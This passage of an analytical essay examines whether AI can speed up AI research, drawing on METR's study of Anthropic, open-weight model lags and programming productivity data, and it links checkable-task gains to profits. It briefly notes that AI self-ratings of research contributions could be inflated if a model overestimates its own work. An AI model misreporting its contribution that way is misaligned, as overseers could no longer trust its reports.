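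The timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged, but growth would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Software efficiency would also have to double 17 times instead of 8.5, an increase of more than 100,000 times. Progress could well reach some limit before then.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r measures, and the second is a shortage of computing power or data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Models can partly do without this text in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, because they learn from their own checked attempts. Biology may still need slow and expensive experiments.

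The third friction is work that AI can't do. In theory, automation could overcome it by spreading fast enough through both software and hardware research, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain. There are already signs of this friction at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

The fourth limit is time. A training run can take three months or more, and researchers can't use the better model until the run ends. Burtsev shows how this limits even an actor with unlimited computing power. If each improvement leads to two more in the next generation, gains can double at most once per generation. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though it is unclear how far this can go.

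### When experiments run out of chips

Computing power is the constraint that matters most for a compute-rich actor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI makes research labour abundant, the chips for running experiments could become the scarce input.

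AI could make research labour very abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. They say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

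How much this workforce could achieve depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. The table shows three simple cases for a company whose research labour grows a thousandfold. The company initially spends a third of its research budget on labour and two-thirds on experiments.

| Relation between labour and experiments | Effort with the same chips | Effort with ten times the chips for experiments |
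|---|---|---|
| Every idea needs a fixed amount of testing | 1 times | 10 times |
| Each can partly replace the other | 10 times | 46 times |
| Each can fully replace the other | 334 times | 340 times |

If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, the thousandfold workforce adds nothing without more chips, and an actor with ten times the chips does ten times as much research. If thinking can fully replace experiments, the extra chips for experiments add only 2%. The last column leaves out the extra AI researchers that an actor with more chips could run, so it understates the overall advantage of having more chips.

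Researchers don't know which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace experiments with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Much depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in the largest models. If they do, a company can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. If tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

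Some improvements are also useful only at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it uses little. An actor with less computing power might test such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it. But researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, because computing power has grown so fast. An actor short of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, and academic groups already do some of this work.

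Good judgement also reduces the need for chips. If one team's ideas work one time in five and another's one time in ten, the first team needs half as many experiments per success.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose promising questions, tell a real effect from an accident, and know when to give up. It is the least checkable part of AI research, because a choice of question may take years to prove right and nobody finds out what would have happened with a different one.

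AI does well at small decisions of this kind. Anthropic compared Claude's choices during research projects with its own researchers' choices. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, because someone has already decided what counts as progress.

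Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The original authors then judged the results.

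The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. In a run on one of the papers, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, this test is closer to real research than most benchmarks, and the agents failed at the part benchmarks usually leave out.

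Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Finding out why a training run went wrong also requires judgement, because there are dozens of possible causes and checking each one takes time.

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overestimates AI's contribution would inflate these figures.

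The figure also doesn't show which work Claude did on its own. If it was the most checkable quarter, the remaining work could be much harder to hand over. If Claude did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from helping people with the work they still lead.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the most thorough outside study yet of how much AI speeds up AI research. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

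METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in the words of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

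An assistant that makes every researcher faster could double the pace of progress without the feedback loop reaching the threshold at which each gain produces a large enough further gain for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's other inputs also changed.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This happens to be close to the factor of 11.7, or e^(16/6.5), that Cunningham's threshold would require over 16 points. But METR considers the answers very weak evidence, and the internal model is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research effort had grown twelvefold, the company's pace should have much more than doubled.

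One reason for the difference is that people use labour on less valuable work when it costs less. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa includes the example of engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work. If every project needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that Anthropic's engineers now write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth the effort. One commenter reported testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

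METR's main measure also measures checkable work. Infobae notes that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, so they may overstate the real improvement. The narrow acceleration in Cunningham's model would produce the same pattern. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

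Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. He points out that Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but extrapolating from one year of benchmark scores assumes that the uncheckable part of research will speed up too.

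The study also shows that a lead can easily stay hidden. The estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's report before publication. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

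### When rivals gain from the same research

Secrecy matters because improvements spread between companies through papers, software and people who change jobs. Burtsev shows that this spread can make progress across the whole field accelerate by itself, even if no single company's progress would.

Suppose there are two equal companies, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company would accelerate from its own improvements alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two companies, so the field accelerates.

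The lead shrinks in the meantime. If one company gets ahead by a single improvement, that improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the company and 0.4 at its rival in the next round, a gap of 0.3. In the round after that, the company gains 0.65 and its rival 0.56, a gap of 0.09. The gap grows in this example only if each improvement leads to over 1 more further improvement at the company that made it than at its rival. With 1.2 at the company and 0.1 at the rival, the gap grows by 10% a round. With 1.2 and 0.4, it shrinks by 20% a round, even though each company could now accelerate on its own.

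## How long a lead lasts

A company can catch up with a faster rival if it learns enough from the rival's improvements. How much it can learn depends on what the rival has produced, and checkable results are unusually easy to learn from.

### Why checkable results are hard to keep exclusive

Anyone with the verifier can confirm a published result. If a company releases a formal proof or a faster program, its rivals can often check it and start using it the same day, without trusting the company or repeating its search. A rival that obtains a negotiating plan, by contrast, still has to work out whether it is good.

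Knowing that a problem can be solved also helps rivals. In Epoch AI's test on 68 open Erdős problems, one attempt at each with GPT-6 Astra cost about $37,000, of which the three successful attempts accounted for about $870. A rival that had the same model and knew which three problems to try could have skipped the other 65. It might have needed a few extra attempts, since Astra solved one of the three only half the time, but it would still have saved most of the money.

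The owner of a secret method can prove that it works without revealing it. Someone who could factor large numbers quickly, for example, could factor one that a rival picks. But the rival would then know that such a method exists.

News of a result can also spread before publication. Anthropic showed drafts of its theoretical attack on two new encryption standards to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it on 30 November. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), other researchers heard about the attack after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. GCHQ's secret lead in public-key cryptography lasted for years, but far fewer outsiders were working on that subject.

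### Five outputs compared

Some results are easier to protect than others. The ratings in this table are rough.

| Output | Can its owner hide it? | Can rivals copy it? | What makes it obsolete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Yes, though rumours spread | At once, if the proof is public | A stronger theorem, though the old one stays true |
| Kernel | Yes, if it runs only in the owner's data centres | At once from the code, otherwise by searching again | A new chip or model design, often within a year or two |
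| Chip design | Partly, because buyers can take the chip apart | Slowly, and only with a place at a factory | The next generation, in one to three years |
| Software vulnerability | Yes, until someone uses it or finds it too | At once, from an attack or a published fix | A fix that users have installed |
| Trained model | The weights yes, the answers no once it is on sale | At once with the weights, partly by training on its answers | A better model, often within months |

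A kernel is easy to use in secret because it saves its owner money without anyone outside seeing it. But rivals can run their own searches and may find one just as fast.

Others can discover a vulnerability while it is still useful. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 researchers used a Chinese model to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

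A trained model is the most valuable of the five because it can produce the other four. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files, so a thief could steal in hours a model that took months to make, though the thief would still need chips to run it.

### How quickly open systems matched AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a good test of how long a lead in automatic search lasts. When Google announced it in May 2025, it kept the program private but described how it works and published results that anyone could check. The programmer Asankhaya Sharma released an open version, OpenEvolve, the same month.

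One of the published problems is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the previous record, from 2012, as 2.634 and AlphaEvolve's result as 2.63586. By September, Sakana AI had an open system that, according to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), passed AlphaEvolve's score in fewer than 150 program evaluations. Its best score was 2.63598.

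The improvement is tiny but real. ShinkaEvolve's verifier allows overlaps of up to one ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. Shrinking all 26 radii by a ten-millionth would remove the overlaps and lower the score by 0.0000026, far less than ShinkaEvolve's lead of about 0.00012.

Open systems have since matched the result cheaply. *CodeEvolve* passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The calls cost about $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it needed about 400 calls, but they cost about $35. By October 2026, *EvoAlloc* (2026) was using the 26 circles as a routine test problem.

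Other results have been harder to match. The table gives the best scores reported in *CodeEvolve*, which took the figures for AlphaEvolve and ThetaEvolve from their developers.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ThetaEvolve | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | not reported | 2.93957 |
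| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.93009 | not reported | 3.93794 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50316 | 1.50313 | 1.51343 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.96102 | 0.94690 | 0.90114 |

The first autocorrelation inequality concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn from the same distribution on a short interval. The task is to choose that distribution so that the distribution of the sum has the lowest possible peak. ThetaEvolve, which uses a small open-weight model, slightly improved on the score of Google's AlphaEvolve. But *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) points out that ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's published solution and ended with a very similar one. The system described in that paper started from scratch and reached 1.50286, so by January 2026 outsiders could beat Google's result without building on its solution.

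An open search program is not always enough to catch up. The CodeEvolve team also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B on the same budget. On the 26-circle problem, OpenEvolve reached 2.6245 and ShinkaEvolve 2.6155, both below the 2012 record. ShinkaEvolve's much better score in September came from a run that used a mix of commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The team may have tuned its own system better than its competitors', but the model probably mattered too. Some of the outsiders who caught up with Google did so by paying to use models from other compute-rich companies.

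These problems are also among the easiest to copy, because anyone can write a program that checks whether circles overlap, whereas a scheduling rule for Google's data centres can be tested there only by Google. Outsiders don't know whether rivals have matched the savings AlphaEvolve made inside Google or, if they have, how long it took.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from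 January 2023 to October 2025.

A company's public model stays ahead of the best model anyone can download for roughly four months. Its lead over the nearest rival is usually shorter. In Epoch's data, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in their scores.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, they performed about as well as closed models released four and five months before them. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.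 The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, and other results support this warning. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall. The lag can also change with the next release. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 had not narrowed it.

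Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones, probably because some developers train on the public questions or very similar ones. Researchers often run open-weight models through outside providers to protect private questions, and faults at those providers may explain some of the difference.

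The post also suggests that the lag is even longer in real work, because developers train on checkable tasks, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Large closed companies have more customers, so they get more feedback from real use. If this is right, followers can close a lead in checkable tasks more easily than a lead in the tasks that companies want done.

More recent figures also depend on how one counts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily and falls when someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is more informative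 than the figure for any one date.

### What could lengthen a lead

All these studies compare public models, but a company can use its best model privately. Anthropic found its attack on the encryption standards with unreleased versions of Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). If a closed company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer uses its own for one month, a public lag of four months means a real lag of six.

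Open-weight developers may also become less open. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay was short, but a developer could withhold the weights altogether if it considered a model too dangerous.

Concentrated computing power is another barrier. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. The US also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have partly got around these limits by renting chips in other Asian countries, but the US has tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai has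 reportedly delayed releases as a result, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips.

So far, followers have lagged less than their shortage of chips would suggest. Epoch estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the training compute of GPT-5, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7. Better engineering, extra training for benchmarks or copying may explain the rest of the gap in compute. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

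One way to copy a better model is distillation, which is training another model on its answers. Many people think Chinese companies have relied on it heavily, though several of the companies deny this. American companies now try to block it, for instance by hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware forecasts that these defences and the chip restrictions could widen the gap to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag gives no sign of this yet, but new restrictions would take months to affect finished models.

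A rival whose model is as good as the leader's may still be unable to run as many copies. With a tenth of the chips, it can run only about a tenth as many. A model that needs less computing power per task may make up for some of this. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, although prices don't show exactly how much computing power each model used.

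### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. If this length doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a factor of 1.74.

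With a four-month lag and a steady four-month doubling time, the leader can always handle tasks twice as long as the follower can. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. This could happen if AI research passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The table shows the length of task each actor can handle, as a multiple of the leader's starting level. The follower reaches each level four months after the leader.

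| Month | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Shortening: leader | Shortening: follower | Shortening: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 17 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 148 | 17 | 8.6 |

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the same four months are worth more than four times as much by month 16. Progress would have to slow down before month 20, because under the formula all the later doublings would fit into those next four months and the leader's ability would become infinite.

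The result also depends on how the follower makes progress. A four-month delay is reasonable to assume if the follower does its own research with similar resources. If it instead copies the leader quickly enough to stay one doubling behind, the ratio remains 2 and the delay shrinks to two months by month 12 and one month by month 16.

A leader also needs time to use its advantage. It can run a new kernel almost as soon as the kernel has been checked, and so benefit for the whole four months of its lead. In the chip programme described earlier, a finished design takes 18 months to turn into working hardware. A company that gets a better design tool four months before its rival may get its chips four months earlier, but by then the rival will have had the same tool for over a year.

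## From better code to profit and growth

A company whose software is better than its rivals' for a few months can make money from that lead. How much it makes depends on how much the improvement increases demand and how soon competition lowers prices. Programming offers the best evidence because it is the most commercially important checkable domain and AI has already made many programmers faster.

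### Why faster work on some tasks adds so little

Most products need several kinds of work. A banking app needs code, but it also needs a security review, a licence and customers. Economists often describe how such inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is productivity in the tasks AI does, and H is productivity in the tasks people still do. All three start at 1. The weight θ is the share of tasks AI does. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of the other. Tasks are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

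If σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/(θ/A + (1 − θ)/H), which is Amdahl's law again as long as H stays at 1. If AI does half the tasks and its productivity grows without limit, θ/A approaches zero and output only doubles, approaching 1/0.5, or 2. If AI does a tenth of the tasks, output approaches 1/0.9, a gain of 11%.

The table shows how much the result depends on σ. Each entry is output as a multiple of its starting level.

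| σ | Half the tasks, 10 times as productive | Half, unlimited | A tenth, 10 times as productive | A tenth, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit | 1.26 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit | 1.48 | no limit |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in 2019. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but growth could become explosive if AI took over all the work of producing goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on their model and set σ at 0.3, based mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. At that value, a tenfold improvement in AI's performance on its tasks brings nearly as much gain as an unlimited one.

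These figures assume that people stay in the jobs they had. If AI takes over half the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, twice as many people work on each remaining task. With σ at one half, output then quadruples instead of doubling. If AI takes over a tenth of the tasks, the gain is 23% instead of 11%. Retraining takes time, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to the first few years.

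Complementarity also affects who gets paid. In the case where half the tasks become ten times as productive, the share of income going to the suppliers of those tasks falls from 50% to 9% under competition. Total output is larger, but the suppliers earn only a third of what they earned before. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously.

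Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 and had only improved their machines for the old ones, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth from an AI that keeps getting better at proofs and programs without taking on other work would be limited in much the same way.

### A company that doubled its programmers' output

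*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before merging it. The company paid for AI tools and set no limit on their use.

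By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the rise includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that output was 1.46 times as high with AI at April's level of use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, which may have biased this estimate. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, with wide margins of error.

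Computing power was not the main constraint. Monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Spending on the tool was still a small part of what an engineer costs, and the company was willing to pay for more.

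The company was short of reviewers. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, though this measure would miss problems that take years to appear.

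The limit is therefore partly a choice, because a company can relax it by trusting automatic review if it accepts the risk of mistakes that its reviewers would have caught. Better verifiers would reduce this risk, while spending more computing power on writing code would only lengthen the queue for review. Old code is another limit. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% might be due to chance.

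He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have such generous budgets or so many new projects.

### More code, fewer extra products

A merged change doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. As a check, they ran the same comparison for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect.

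The table shows developers' output after adopting three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The first generation completes code as the developer types, the second writes code under supervision, and the third works alone.

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
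| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. The release figure excludes the third generation, which can't publish a release by itself. An earlier paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%.

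Demirer and colleagues fitted a production function to the stages between a line of code and a release, using the first generation of tools. They estimated σ at about 0.25 and the weight on work arriving from the previous stage at about 0.75. With those values, the tools, which more than tripled the amount of code, should raise releases by about 9%, and unlimited code would raise them by about the same amount. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that every stage is alike, but it suggests that further improvements in code-writing alone would have added few releases. The second generation of tools raised releases by 20%, apparently because it also helped with later stages.

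The last stage is finding users. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months didn't rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new apps didn't rise on Google's Android store either, and downloads of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser fell.

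Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people have no time to discover them. Either way, test suites don't check for what limits the apps' use. But their data don't cover software that companies buy or write for their own use, such as an internal program that saves a bank $10 million a year but has no downloads.

### What the laboratories earn

Companies are evidently willing to pay for these tools. The table gives the annualised revenue of the two best-known AI laboratories, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The companies published the earlier figures. The latest two come from Reuters, which cited one source, and Axios, which cited several unnamed ones.

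| Date | Company | Annualised revenue | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | $2 billion | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | over $20 billion | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | Axios |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | about $1 billion | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | over $5 billion | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $14 billion | Anthropic |
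| July 2026 | Anthropic | over $65 billion | Reuters |

If the latest figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. In 2025, Hilton forecast that the industry's next tenfold increase would take four years, but it seems to have taken little more than one.

Part of this money comes directly from programming, a checkable domain. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, or about 18% of its revenue. The full share from programming must be higher, because other companies' programming tools also run on its models. But both laboratories were still losing money in 2025.

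### Markets where a better answer is the product

In a few industries a company can turn a checked improvement into money without waiting for reviewers or new customers.

Cloud computing is the simplest case, because the provider can sell the capacity it saves. Amazon's cloud business had sales of about $108 billion in 2024 and an operating profit of about $40 billion. If it recovered 0.7% of its capacity, as AlphaEvolve did for Google, it could sell about another $750 million of computing a year from the same machines. That would raise profit by about 2%, which would easily pay for the search but wouldn't change Amazon's position in the market.

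Delivery companies have optimised their routes for decades. UPS finished introducing a route-planning program called ORION to its American drivers in 2016, after more than ten years of work, and expected it to save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year. That money would be about 0.6% of its revenue. A better algorithm could shorten the routes further, but the company would still need vans, drivers and someone at home to receive the parcel.

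Trading comes closest to a business made entirely of checkable tasks, since each trade has a measurable profit or loss. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the mathematician Jim Simons's Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Its managers capped it at around $10 billion and returned outsiders' money. A fund that trades too much moves prices against itself, so ten times as much capital would not have earned ten times the profit.

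Faster trading also brings limited rewards. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found that traders race each other to use new information, often winning by a few millionths of a second. They estimated that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. A trader who was always first could take most of this, but it is small compared with the laboratories' revenue.

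Trading also has a large specification gap. A strategy can be scored quickly and exactly on past prices, but a search through millions of strategies will find some that did well by luck. A search with more computing power will find more of these lucky strategies, and the trader can only tell them from ones that work by risking money or waiting for new prices.

### Revenue that buys more computing power

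A laboratory's profits matter more if it can use them to extend its technical lead. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop to their model of AI research in which a more capable AI brings in more revenue, the laboratory spends the revenue on more chips, and the chips help to produce a more capable AI. One laboratory can repeat this loop many times while the wider economy hardly changes, as long as its purchases don't drive up chip prices.

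OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described something like it in January 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its revenue grew tenfold. These figures don't show which caused which. OpenAI bought much of the capacity with investors' money and needed more chips to serve more customers.

The same numbers give a very rough estimate of the loop's strength. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.3-fold in 2025. Tripling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is about a year's progress, adds about 14 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The natural log of revenue therefore rose by ln(3.3)/14, or about 0.085, per point. Multiplying this by 6.5, as in the earlier estimate for AI research, gives a loop strength of about 0.55.

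On its own, this is well below the threshold of 1. But in Cunningham's model the revenue loop adds to the research loop, which has an estimated strength of 0.56. Together they reach about 1.1, just enough for progress to accelerate without any other growth in inputs. Counting the extra chips for experiments would raise the total.

The estimate is fragile because it attributes all of OpenAI's growth to better models. If half of that growth came from marketing or from customers slowly discovering what the models can do, the total would fall to about 0.8. The loop also depends on the supply of chips. Even a well-funded laboratory has to wait for factories, memory and electricity, and when several laboratories compete for the same supplies, part of their revenue goes towards the higher prices charged by Nvidia and its suppliers.

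### Who keeps the gain when rivals cut prices

Suppose every company spends $1 to answer a batch of queries, and competition holds the price close to $1. One company finds kernels that cut its cost to 80 cents. It can keep charging just under $1 and earn almost 20 cents per batch. Once its rivals have equally good kernels, the price falls to about 80 cents and customers get the whole saving. At 30 billion batches a year, a permanent lead would be worth about $6 billion a year, while a four-month lead would be worth about $2 billion in total.

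AI prices have fallen fast. Stanford's AI Index found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Five months later, OpenAI cut the price of that model's successor by 80%.

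Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a laboratory can charge a high price only for abilities newer than that. Innovators in other industries also often keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of it since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers.

Revenue can still grow while prices fall if people find enough new uses. This has happened at the laboratories so far, and it doesn't contradict the shrinking income share in the production function. The share going to computers also rose for several years before it fell.

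A compute-rich actor is better protected against price cuts than a company whose only advantage is an algorithm. Once a rival with fewer chips runs out of capacity, the larger company can charge the remaining customers more than its costs, even if the rival's model is just as good. If chips stay scarce, most of the lasting profit may come from owning capacity, and the secret improvements mainly let that capacity do more work.

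### Profitable firms, dominant firms and national growth

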